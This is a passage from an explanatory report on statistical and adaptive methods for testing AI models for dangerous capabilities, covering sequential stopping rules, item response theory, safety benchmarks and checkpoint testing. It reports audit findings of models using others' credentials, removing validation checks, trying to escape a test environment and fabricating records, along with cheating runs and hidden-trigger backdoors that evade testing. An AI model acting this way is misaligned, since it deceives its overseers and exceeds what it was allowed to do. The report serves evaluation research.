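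Testing several capabilities at once also weakens each conclusion. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the absence of a capability as a claim that testers must establish statistically, and they include corrections for testing many capabilities together. The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of capabilities. Suppose a model fails 100 tasks in each of ten areas. To be 95% confident about all ten areas together, testers can allow only a 0.5% chance of error in each, so the upper bound on the model's success rate in each area rises from 3% to about 5%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones were too small to support the policy claims that came with them.

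The strength of a test's evidence depends on how differently the test turns out for safe and unsafe models, and adding tasks is often an expensive way to strengthen it. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of experts gets harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 9. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to get the same evidence by distinguishing a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. But if the experts also succeeded against 85% of safe models, their failure would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5. These rates are illustrative, since hardly anyone has measured the real ones, but they suggest that a developer with money for a screening test should often spend it on better elicitation before buying more questions.

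### When to stop

Suppose testers want to distinguish a model that solves a worrying 20% of tasks from one that solves 5%, and will accept a 5% chance of error in either direction. The usual approximation gives a fixed test length of about 46 tasks, but an exact calculation gives 50, because successes come only in whole numbers. If the testers flag any model that solves at least 6 of the 50, they will miss the 20% model 4.8% of the time and falsely flag the 5% model 3.8% of the time. Lowering the cutoff to 4 would reduce misses to 0.6% but raise false alarms to 24%. Testers can often guess the result long before the last task.

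The statistician Abraham Wald developed a more economical method in the 1940s for checking the quality of manufactured goods. In his sequential probability ratio test, testers keep a running score. After each task, they add the logarithm of how much more likely the result is for a capable model than for an incapable one:

- A success adds ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39.
- A failure adds ln(0.80/0.95) = −0.17.

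Testers stop and flag the model if the score rises to +2.94, stop and clear it if the score falls to −2.94, and otherwise set another task. These boundaries come from the permitted error rates. Testers should flag a capable model 95% of the time and an incapable one 5% of the time, which makes a flag 19 times as likely for the capable model, and ln 19 = 2.94. Likewise, clearing should be 19 times as likely for an incapable model, which gives the lower boundary.

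The test therefore clears a model after 18 straight failures, while three successes in the first ten tasks are enough to flag a model. Each success offsets about eight failures.

The average length of the test is the average final score divided by the average change in score per task. An incapable model ends at about −2.94 in 95% of cases and +2.94 in the other 5%, for an average of −2.65. Its score falls by an average of 0.094 per task, so the test takes about 28 tasks. A capable model's score rises by an average of 0.14 per task, so the test takes about 19. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove a general lower bound that gives the same two numbers, so no other stopping rule with these error rates could have lower averages. Actual averages are a few tasks higher, because the last task usually carries the score somewhat past the boundary.

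This saves roughly 40% of the 46 tasks for an incapable model and nearly 60% for a capable one. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) studied an idealised version in which evidence arrives continuously. With 5% error rates in both directions, Wald's test saved 51% on average. The saving was always between 36% and 75%, and grew as the permitted error rates shrank. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent, which fits the figure for the incapable model.

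If misses are worse than false alarms, the testers can choose unequal boundaries. With a 1% miss rate and a 20% false alarm rate, they would clear a model at −4.38 and flag it at +1.60. It would then take 26 straight failures to clear a model, but only two successes in the first eight tasks to flag it. This seems sensible for a screening test, but Doerks and colleagues show that with unequal error rates the saving can shrink almost to nothing, at least for whichever kind of model takes longer to test.

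The method requires tasks to come in random order, because a series that starts with the easy ones would produce too many flags. Some tests run much longer than average, especially when the true success rate lies between the two values, so testers need a maximum length and a rule for tests that reach it without a result. For screening, the cautious rule is to flag them.

The two success rates also largely determine how many tasks the test needs. If the testers want to distinguish 5% from 10% instead of from 20%, the averages rise from 28 and 19 tasks to about 159 and 128. Engineers who validate driver assistance systems have the same problem. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the usual way of choosing the alternative rate is arbitrary but has a large effect on how much testing is needed. Ideally, an AI developer would derive the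 rates from the harm a model at each level of ability could do, but that is much harder than running the test.

Testers who check the results as they come in, but have no such stopping rule, will make more errors than they expect. For example, a tester might be probing a capable model with a success rate of 20%. After every task, the tester checks whether the results so far would rule out that rate with 95% confidence in a test planned to end there, and clears the model as soon as they do. The tester could clear it after 14 failures in a row, one success in 22 tasks, two in 30, and so on. The chance of wrongly clearing the model is below 5% at each of these points alone, but the tester has many chances to make that error. The chance of having cleared the model is about 12% by the 50th task, and would approach 100% with unlimited tasks.

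*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well AI models understand financial charts, notes that evaluators routinely stop early because they run out of money, a company withdraws the model, or the results so far lead them to stop. Stopping for lack of money is harmless if the decision has nothing to do with the scores, but stopping because the scores look reassuring raises the miss rate.

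Wald's test avoids this problem for a reason that *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains for a broader family of tests, by treating the score as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with one dollar. A success multiplies the money by 4 and a failure multiplies it by 0.84, which are the exponentials of the two steps above. If the model is incapable, the game is fair, since 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.84 is 1, and the gambler can't expect to gain by choosing when to stop. The chance of ever having 19 dollars is at most 1 in 19, or 5.3%, however often the gambler checks. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the general result, known as Ville's inequality. To limit misses, testers can play the reverse game, which is fair if the model is capable.

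Recent methods apply the same idea to more complicated decisions. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) presents a procedure for making a three-way decision about an updated model. The procedure keeps the probability of a wrong decision below a chosen limit no matter when people stop labelling results. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, show how to turn any test of fixed length into one that allows early stopping. At each step, testers calculate how likely the original test is to reject the starting hypothesis, and they stop once that probability is high enough. A developer could therefore keep its existing benchmarks and change only the rule for when to stop.

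### From a sample of tasks to a whole capability

A capability usually covers many kinds of task, and the calculations above only apply to tasks similar to those in the test. A model that fails at hacking web servers may be better at hacking phones. Wu and colleagues ask how many tests it takes to learn how well a model does in each of m environments, which might be different subjects, languages or types of computer system. The testers know the environments and want every estimate to be within ε of the true value with high probability.

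If the environments have nothing in common, the number of tests has to grow at least in proportion to m/ε². The proof uses environments with one question each, where the model's success rate is slightly above or slightly below one half and can't be inferred from its answers to the other questions. Determining whether the rate is above or below one half takes on the order of 1/ε² attempts, and testers have to do this for each of the m environments. The number of tests has to grow this fast even if testers only want to know about the worst environment, which is often what matters for safety, because they don't know in advance which one it is. With a margin of 5 percentage points, 1/ε² is 400, so 50 unrelated environments would require about 20,000 tests, ignoring a constant factor.

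If the environments overlap, one test can provide evidence about several of them. The testers draw tasks from a common pool and weight each result by how much more often the task occurs in a given environment than in the pool. Wu and colleagues measure the overlap with a number V, called the χ²-radius. It is small if there is a pool from which no environment differs very much, and it never needs to exceed m. The number of tests is then at most proportional to

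(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²,

where δ is the permitted chance of error. Suppose, for instance, that each environment consists of a different half of a shared set of questions. V is then at most 1, and going from 50 environments to 1,000 increases the bound by less than half (for δ = 5%). With separate environments, the same change would multiply the number of tests by 20.

The dependence on V appears unavoidable, although the proof requires that no environment puts too much weight on tasks that almost never occur in the pool. Some growth with the logarithm of m is also necessary, even when V is small and even if the testers choose each question based on the previous answers.

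The choice of environments is therefore very important for a small screening test. If success at one kind of hacking strongly predicts success at another, the test can sample a few kinds and leave out the rest. But two abilities that have so far gone together in older models may not go together in a new one, and the theorem gives no protection against that because it requires overlap in the tasks themselves.

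Wu and colleagues' second main result concerns rules that must hold without exception. A developer might want to show that a model can add any two numbers correctly, or that it will never give working instructions for a certain weapon, however someone phrases the request. An average is not enough to show this, because the claim covers every possible input.

To prove this, suppose the model is perfect with probability one half and otherwise fails on one block of W consecutive inputs, at a random position among 2^n. If the testers make T queries, their chance of hitting the block is at most T × W / 2^n. If this bound is at most one quarter, all the flawed model's answers will be correct at least three quarters of the time, and the testers then can't tell it from the perfect one. Whatever they conclude from those answers is wrong for one of the two models, so they err at least three eighths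 of the time overall.

Choosing each question based on the earlier answers doesn't help. Every answer is correct until the testers hit the block, so they could have chosen the whole series of questions beforehand.

There are roughly 1.1 trillion ways to add two numbers of 20 binary digits each, which go up to about a million. After a million queries, testers could not reliably tell a perfect model from one that gets a block of 275,000 sums wrong. Such a flaw requires only a check of whether the input lies between two fixed numbers, and the theorem holds even for small circuits that can do little more than that.

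This result is compatible with the rule of three. A million correct answers to randomly chosen sums show that the average error rate is below about 3 in a million, and 275,000 errors in 1.1 trillion is only 1 in 4 million. Such a model is excellent for ordinary use. The hidden block matters if someone can find it or already knows where it is, for instance because they trained the model to behave differently after a secret phrase. With a dangerous capability, the pattern is reversed, and the model fails on every task the testers try but succeeds on a small set they don't. No practical number of failures can prove that the model can never do something, though one confirmed success is enough to refute that claim.

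It is less clear how far this applies to real language models, because the proof covers Boolean circuits, and Wu and colleagues say only that they expect similar results for neural networks. The proof also assumes that testers see only the model's answers, so it leaves open whether inspecting the model's internals could work better. For some families of models, a small test is enough. A parity function, for example, checks whether the number of ones among certain input digits is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random questions would expose a wrong one with a probability above 99.9%. If a model's inability were similarly spread over all tasks of some kind, a short screening test could establish it. Nobody has shown that dangerous capabilities follow this pattern, and many probably don't.

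These limits apply to large benchmark suites as much as to small tests. Going from 100 tasks to 10,000 lowers the bound after a clean run from 3% to 0.03%, which is valuable if rare successes are dangerous. But if all 10,000 tasks come from the same narrow source, or the same weak prompting holds the model back on all of them, the larger suite only measures more precisely how the model performs under those conditions. The developer would then do better to run 500 tasks in each of several environments and spend the rest of the money on elicitation. Wu and colleagues suggest treating evaluation as a sequence of decisions, in which testers choose questions to probe the capability they care about, instead of relying on a single fixed suite. Their own theorem shows that this approach can't prove that a rule has no exceptions, but it may still greatly reduce the testing needed to estimate average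 ability.

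## Choosing each test from the last result, compared with one fixed benchmark suite

Wald's stopping rule reduces the number of tasks needed, but the tasks come in random order. An adaptive test also chooses each task. After each answer, testers update their estimate of the model's ability, then ask the question that should improve the estimate most. This is staged probing with one question per stage. Exam designers have used adaptive tests on people since at least the 1980s.

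### How an adaptive test works

Most adaptive tests rely on item response theory, which explains each answer by the ability of the test-taker and the properties of the question. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use a common version, in which a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The difficulty b is on the same scale as ability, so a model with θ = b has an even chance of success. The discrimination a determines how steeply the chance rises around that point. Testers estimate both numbers for every question from the results of many older models. They can then test a new model as follows:

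1. Start with an ability estimate of 0, the middle of the scale.
2. Calculate a²P(1 − P) for every unused question at the current estimate. This is the question's information, and the testers set the question with the most.
3. Re-estimate the ability from all the answers so far.
4. Calculate the standard error, which is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Stop if it is small enough or the budget has run out, and otherwise return to step 2.

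P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so the test favours questions that the model has about an even chance of answering correctly. A question with discrimination 2 gives 1 unit of information if its difficulty matches the model's ability. If the question is 3 points too hard, it gives only 0.01 units, because the model will almost certainly fail it.

Suppose all questions have discrimination 2, and the testers start by assuming that abilities follow a standard normal distribution. The first question has difficulty 0. The model gets it right, and the estimate of its ability rises to 0.52. The next question has difficulty 0.52, and another correct answer raises the estimate to 0.91. The model then fails a question of difficulty 0.91, and the estimate falls to 0.62. A standard error of 0.32 requires about 10 units of information, and a question perfectly matched to the model's ability provides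 1 unit, so the test would take about ten questions even if all of them were perfectly matched.

In screening, the question that settles the decision fastest can differ from the one that measures a model best. Suppose the capability threshold is at ability 2 and the model is at −1. A model at the threshold would fail a question of difficulty 2 half the time, so a failure only halves the odds that this model is at the threshold rather than at −1. On a question of difficulty 0.5, a model at the threshold would succeed 95% of the time and one at −1 only 5% of the time. One failure there cuts the odds by a factor of about 20, more than four failures on the harder question would. Testers can therefore clear weak models quickly with medium questions, but this relies heavily on capable models rarely failing those questions for other reasons, such as a program misreading the answer.

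### What the choice of questions saves

Hofmann and colleagues fitted the formula to the results of 102 models on six benchmarks, then tested checkpoints of six other models. They used a short test on one benchmark to predict how a checkpoint would rank on a different benchmark for the same ability. The table gives the average error of the prediction, in places:

| Questions | Random choice, scored by accuracy | Random choice, scored by ability | Adaptive choice, scored by ability |
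|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Fifty adaptive questions predicted the rank slightly better than 500 random ones scored in the ordinary way. With 100 questions, about three quarters of the improvement came from scoring the answers by estimated ability, and the rest came from the choice of questions. A developer could therefore get much of this benefit by keeping a random set and changing only the scoring. The choice of questions mattered more for noise. The measure of how much the score jumps between checkpoints fell from 19.8 to 17.8 with the new scoring, and to 6.1 when the test also chose the questions.

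Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used data from more than 3,000 models and a formula that allows for lucky guesses. Their test selects each question at random from the five most informative, so that one type of question doesn't dominate, and has a minimum of 30 questions. It needed 30 to 89 questions per benchmark. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, ability estimates from 41 of the 5,600 questions differed by 0.157 on average from estimates based on all of them, which is a small error because the models' abilities range from about −3 to 3. tinyBenchmarks, a fixed selection of about 100 questions per benchmark from 2024, had larger errors on all five benchmarks.

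The savings from adaptive testing look smaller when it is compared with a random sample of similar size instead of the full benchmark. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a simulation with 2,815 medical questions, in which an adaptive test stopped after 58 on average, 98% fewer than the full set. In tests of exactly 50 questions, the typical error was 0.40 with adaptive choice and 0.51 with random choice. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, about 81 random questions would have done as well as 50 adaptive ones, so adaptive choice reduced the number of questions by roughly 40%. Most of the remaining reduction came from accepting a larger error, since the full set had an error of only 0.10.

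Short tests work because many benchmark questions are redundant. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers, cites evidence that fewer than a fifth of the questions in some widely used benchmarks give nearly the same results as the full set. The survey also describes two situations in which short tests save less. Telling apart two models of nearly equal ability may take almost the full benchmark. And when new models are much better than the ones that supplied the data, methods that rely on old results may lose their advantage over random sampling. The second situation includes sudden jumps in ability, which early tests most need to catch.

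Most of these studies also measure whether a short test ranks models in the right order. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), an adaptive method used 2% of the full budget and reached a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.75, so it ordered about seven in eight pairs of models correctly. Random sampling reached 0.62, or about four in five pairs.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, studied tests in which models use tools over many steps. These tests cost far more per task than single questions. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had passed. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the agents' ranking, but score predictions became much worse for newer agents and for agents that used different supporting software.

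Ranking models correctly is enough for the first step the Frontier Model Forum describes, where a developer stops testing if a new model does worse than one it has already judged safe. But a capability threshold is a fixed level, so a developer who knows only that a model is the second best of twenty can't tell which side of the threshold it is on.

### Short forms of safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total. They looked for what the benchmarks have in common, using the 134 models that had a valid score on every remaining question. Three underlying traits accounted for 77% of the variation between models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests whose harm depends on context.

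The benchmarks overlap a great deal. Models that do well on HarmBench, which tests whether they refuse harmful requests, nearly always do well on SORRY-Bench too. The same models tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises them for refusing harmless requests. A developer who averages the eight scores counts refusals several times, and can raise the average by making the model refuse more requests, harmful or not.

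About ten adaptive questions were enough to estimate the full scores on these three benchmarks, with 18% to 34% less error than ten random questions. With 25 questions, the advantage fell to between 4% and 21%. With 50, random choice did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. The advantage lasted longer on a combined score for all eight, where random sampling needed about 55 questions to match 25 adaptive ones. So adaptive choice helps most when testers can run only a few questions or want to cover several benchmarks at once, and may be unnecessary for a developer who can run 50 questions on a single benchmark.

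Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found similar variation across six benchmarks. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts, six adaptively selected prompts ranked the models almost as the full benchmark did, with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random prompts. With 38 prompts, the two methods were practically equal. On HarmBench, random selection was as good as adaptive selection from the start. On SafetyBench, random selection reached a correlation of 0.90 after about 556 questions, while adaptive selection still hadn't reached that level after 3,000.

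Most of these benchmarks measure behaviour, specifically what a model refuses to do. The closest to a test of dangerous capability is the biology part of WMDP, a set of questions on hazardous knowledge. A selected 78 of its 1,273 questions gave a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.86 for 78 random ones. Only 29 models had taken this test, and Spagliardi and colleagues held out 10 for checking, so they had to estimate the properties of all the questions from the other 19.

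Estimates from so few models can be misleading. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues divided their models into two halves and picked the 25 AdvBench questions with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, these questions kept only 28% of that discrimination. Some had looked good by chance, and picking the top questions favours those. A correction that pulls extreme estimates towards more ordinary values raised the figure to 68%, but they had far more than 19 models.

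A more basic problem arises when testers look for a capability that no earlier model had. A question that every older model failed doesn't help distinguish between them, so Fonseca Rivera, Spagliardi and Li, with their respective colleagues, all remove such questions before fitting the formula. But testers would want to ask these questions, because the first correct answer to one would be important evidence. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the formula gives all such questions the same maximum difficulty, so it can't distinguish a new model slightly better than its predecessors from one that is far better. They recommend refitting regularly with newer models. Testers could also give every model a few of these questions, whatever the estimate so far.

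A new test may have no earlier results to learn from. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gives this as a reason to use stopping rules that don't need earlier results, especially for safety-critical tasks, where testers may need full coverage anyway.

### Choosing which ability to test next

This kind of adaptive test can choose only from questions that people have already written and tried out. The ACE method (Active learning for Capability Evaluation) chooses among whole capabilities and generates its own questions. A strong language model divides a field into areas and then into specific capabilities, and writes problems and solutions for each capability. In mathematics, this produced 433 capabilities and 11,800 problems, and covered 94% of the skills that Wikipedia lists for the field.

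ACE then places the capabilities on a map, with similar ones close together. Testers measure a model on a few of them, and a statistical method called a Gaussian process estimates its scores on the others and how uncertain each estimate is. The testers can next examine the capability with the most uncertain estimate, or the one whose result would most reduce uncertainty across the whole map. In a trial with OpenAI's o3-mini on 78 mathematical capabilities, both rules reduced the error at a similar rate, but the second reduced uncertainty faster. By testing fewer than half the capabilities, ACE came within 0.01 (root mean squared error) of the result from testing all of them.

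This is a much smaller saving than adaptive tests achieve on single questions, probably because separate capabilities overlap less than questions on one subject. The saving also depends on neighbouring capabilities having similar scores. Special training could make a model unusually good at one capability but ordinary at those near it, and testers who skipped that capability would miss this.

The measure of uncertainty gives little protection against this, because it depends on where the tested capabilities lie on the map, not on how the model scored. A surprisingly high score therefore doesn't in itself lead to more tests nearby. For dangerous capabilities, a better rule might be to test wherever the score could plausibly be highest, given both the estimate and its uncertainty. The ACE paper suggests such a rule for testers who want to find what a model is best at, but its experiments used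 the other two.

ACE also relies on the language model that writes the problems. In a sample of 180 problems, the automatic check accepted 159, and human reviewers found that 158 of those had correct solutions. They also found correct solutions in 14 of the 21 problems it rejected. If those 14 tended to be hard, the finished test would be too easy. The map may also leave out some of what the tested model can do if that model is stronger than the one that drew up the map.

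Microsoft's *ADeLe* uses written criteria to score each task from 0 to 5 on how much it demands of each of 18 abilities, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of a subject. Researchers then run a model on many scored tasks and record, for each ability, the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time. These levels form a profile of the model's strengths and weaknesses, which researchers can compare with a new task's demands to predict whether the model will succeed.

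ADeLe's predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. Whether that is good depends on how often the models pass the tasks, because always predicting success would be 80% accurate for a model that passes 80% of them. Microsoft does report that ADeLe outperformed traditional methods. However, both models date from 2024, and ADeLe may be less accurate for current models on tasks that take hours.

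ADeLe runs a whole set of tasks on each model, so it isn't an adaptive test, but it could help testers build one. Because the criteria apply to the task itself, testers can estimate how demanding a new task is before any model has tried it. The profile could also help them choose the next test after a failure. Suppose a model fails a virology task that requires both expert knowledge and long planning. Testers can then give it a task that requires the same knowledge but little planning to find out which one it lacked.

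A benchmark's name can be a poor guide to what it measures. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* lists among the main findings that current benchmarks often test abilities they weren't designed to test. For instance, a test of logical reasoning may also require specialist knowledge. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on a more demanding one. If the first stage uses a benchmark that tests unintended abilities, a low score might have nothing to do with the capability the developer wants to rule out.

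### Searching for failures

Testers sometimes care more about finding failures than measuring ability. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares ways of choosing tasks for this purpose. In one experiment, GPT-5 worked on a fifth of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems. GPT-5 failed 91.7% of the tasks when a language model chose them, compared with 64.5% when they were chosen at random. Choosing tasks this way helps programmers find faults, but someone who mistook the chosen tasks for a fair sample would put GPT-5's success rate at about 8% instead of 35%.

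OpenAI goes further in its work on alignment, which concerns whether models behave as intended. It runs fixed tests for known problems, monitors real use, and gives AI agents a large amount of computing time to search for new problems. These auditor agents change a task or its surroundings, observe what the model does, and use the result to design the next attempt. They have found models that:

- used other people's credentials to complete a task
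- removed validation checks that blocked their progress
- tried to get out of an isolated test environment to recover lost data
- fabricated records to replace missing ones, without telling the user.

When such a finding reveals a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI confirms it and builds a new fixed test from it. The company can then compare models under the same conditions and check whether a countermeasure works. The audits are poorly suited to comparing models because each one proceeds differently. An agent might find a problem in one model after ten attempts and in another after a thousand, and the difference could come from luck or the agent's choices.

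OpenAI doesn't say which of the four findings its fixed tests had missed, how often the behaviour occurred, or how long the agents had to search. It already had fixed tests for agents that get around restrictions or exceed their permissions, so some of the findings may be new versions of known problems. The findings also show how a model behaved when something blocked it, whereas a capability test tries to establish the most a model can do. The same kind of search might work for capabilities, with an agent that keeps improving the prompts and tools until the model succeeds, but OpenAI's audits are not evidence that it does.

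### What one large suite does better

Every model that takes a fixed suite answers the same questions, which makes the results easy to compare and reproduce. Adaptive tests give each model its own set of questions. Item response theory can still put all the models on one scale, but only if each question's difficulty is the same for every model. If a new model saw some of the questions in training, they are easier for that model alone, and its score can't be reliably compared with the others. Ling and colleagues advise testers to keep a complete record of each test's path. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend a short fixed set where comparability matters most.

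Fixing the tasks in advance also leaves less room for the kind of discretion OpenAI's committee has over deep dives. Nobody can steer a suite once it has started, as long as the company publishes all the results.

A fixed suite can also be faster. Suppose a test has 50 tasks that take an agent four hours each. Testers with enough computers can run them all at once and finish in four hours. If they instead choose each task based on the last result, the 50 tasks would take more than eight days. Choosing ten tasks at a time would cut this to 20 hours, but each choice would then use less information. A developer who wants an early warning might prefer to pay for the whole suite.

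A large fixed suite also covers more than an adaptive test, which skips questions that seem uninformative based on results from older models. The suite includes those questions, so it has some chance of revealing an ability that nobody was looking for. It can't certify that an ability is absent, for the reasons given in the previous section, but neither can an adaptive test.

An early mistake also distorts the result less in a fixed suite. Suppose that, in the worked example above, a software fault records the model's first correct answer as a failure. The estimate drops to −0.52, so the next two questions are easier. If the model gets both right, the estimate rises to 0.10, whereas three correct answers without the fault would have brought it to 1.23. In a fixed suite of 100 questions, the same fault would lower the score by one percentage point.

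An adaptive test will usually recover from an early error if it runs long enough, and a minimum length, such as the 30 questions that Li and colleagues require, allows time for this. A sequence of separate stages may never correct the error, because a model that the screening test wrongly clears gets no further tests.

Finally, an adaptive test needs a large suite to draw from. Suppose testers run 1,000 questions on 50 older models to estimate the questions' properties, which takes 50,000 answers. If the adaptive test needs only 100 questions, it saves 900 answers per model, so the testers have to use it on 56 new models before it saves more answers than the setup took. Public leaderboards can supply the setup data without new runs, but they don't exist for a developer's private tests. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend running the full benchmark for a single evaluation.

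The experiments in this section can't show whether staged or single evaluation is better at finding dangerous capabilities. They mostly measure how closely a short test reproduces the result of a full benchmark on the same models, so a short test could do well by reproducing a poor benchmark. To compare the two approaches properly, researchers would have to run both a staged sequence and one full assessment on models known to have a dangerous capability and others known to lack it, then record the misses, false alarms and costs of each approach.

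### Where a large suite breaks down

Fixed suites quickly become too easy. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests meant to stay difficult for years are reaching their limits within months. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. By the end of 2025, Armadin considered these benchmarks "totally saturated". Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, so it has an interest in calling standard tests inadequate, but GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench also suggests that they are becoming too easy.

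Better scoring can postpone this. In Spagliardi and colleagues' study, 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on a set of prompts from Anthropic, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. But these differences depend on few answers. A model that scores 99.9% on 1,000 prompts has failed only one, and a second failure could lower its estimate noticeably.

Large suites also contain faulty questions. Hofmann and colleagues checked their tests against a corrected version of MMLU, a broad benchmark of academic knowledge. On average, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 questions with a wrong answer key, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. Strong models do no better than weak ones on many faulty questions, so these questions have low discrimination and the adaptive test avoids them. This protection would be most useful for questions that every older model failed, but it is weakest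 there because the results alone can't show whether such a question is very hard or wrong.

Even with sound tasks, the result can depend on how testers score them. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it obtained 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. More tasks of the same kind would not have narrowed the gap, because it comes from different definitions of success. In an adaptive test, counting a run as a success or a failure would affect not only the result but also which task came next.

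## Testing a model while it is still being trained

A long training run produces many checkpoints, which are unfinished versions of the model, and a developer can test any of them. A checkpoint may fail a hacking task because it knows too little about hacking, or because it hasn't yet learned to follow instructions, use tools or keep working until the task is done. Later training teaches those habits, sometimes quickly. To get early warning, the developer has to use a checkpoint's current performance to infer what the model could do after the rest of its training.

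### What a checkpoint can show

The simplest measurement is the model's error in predicting a specialist text, such as a set of virology papers. The developer takes the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averages these logarithms and drops the minus sign to get the error in nats. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has an error of 1.39 nats.

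The relationship between a model's error and its abilities depends on the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, cites evidence that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities when they have the same error, even if they differ in size and design. When the training data differ, the choice of text used to measure error can mislead. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two web collections. On a test of conversational questions, one collection seemed better when error was measured on web text, and the other seemed better when it was measured on computer code.

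Comparing checkpoints from a single run avoids some of this, but developers often change the training data during the run. *No Second Run* (2026), by SII and Xinxu AI, describes the pre-training of 801-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). In one stage, its developers added 134 billion tokens from AI agents working on software tasks. The trend in prediction error before that stage may be a poor guide to how good an agent the model became afterward.

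Developers can also run part of a benchmark on each checkpoint. With a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 16 percentage points for 36 questions and 4.4 for 500. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical problems in reinforcement learning, describes a search agent checkpoint that scored 66.7% on about 36 questions from TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, but only 55.6% on a 500-question evaluation. The developers had been choosing between checkpoints based on such small differences.

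Scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) examined whether models learn grammar better if they first practise on artificial sequences of brackets. A small model that had done so was ahead by 2.93 points at one checkpoint, but 0.28 points behind when scores were averaged over six. Averaging works well for researchers, but it delays warning of a sudden change. If the latest of six scores jumps by 12 points, the average rises by only 2. A developer watching for danger would do better to retest the latest checkpoint with more questions.

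During reinforcement learning, the reward is available without extra testing, but it can be a misleading measure of progress. *What Broke & Why* warns that it can rise while accuracy on separate questions falls, because the model has found a way to earn rewards without doing the task properly. The reward can also lag behind real ability by 50 to 100 training steps, so a flat reward doesn't show that the model has stopped improving.

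None of this reveals abilities that the checkpoint can't yet use. To look for those, the developer can briefly train a copy of the checkpoint further and test the copy. The developers of 801-30B did this because the ranking of raw checkpoints often changed after further training. They briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint, looked at how well it learned, and took the best result from several test procedures as an estimate of its maximum ability. They found that the model had sometimes kept improving while its scores on ordinary benchmarks appeared to stall. Taking the best of several noisy results tends to overestimate ability, but in a screening test overestimating is safer than underestimating.

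A method that takes less compute is to have the raw checkpoint try each task many times. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has an 81% chance of at least one success in 32. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model sometimes does, so these rare successes are a reasonable sign of what it could learn. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to early checkpoints on mathematical problems and found that checkpoints that scored higher over many attempts generally did better afterwards. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) found a similar pattern for robots: among checkpoints that did about equally well on the first attempt, the one with more successes over many attempts gained more from later training. For much earlier checkpoints, the ranking depended on the task and the amount of extra training.

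Predicting which particular problems a model will learn to solve is harder. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) studied two base models, meaning models that have only been through pre-training. The best signal from the base model alone correlated with the gains on individual problems at 0.28 for one model and 0.16 for the other. The gains of a version that had already gone through a different kind of later training predicted these gains better, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.28. A developer could therefore learn more by taking one early checkpoint all the way through the later training than by running more tests on the base model. But even a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation between problems, so a developer can't rule out a specific dangerous skill this way.

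### How often to test

Suppose the chance that a model succeeds at a dangerous task follows an S-curve and rises from 10% to 90% while training computation grows tenfold. In the usual S-curve, the logistic, every doubling of computation multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The odds are 1 to 9 at the start and 9 to 1 at the end, so they grow 81-fold. If computation grows by a factor r, the odds grow by a factor of about

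r^1.91,

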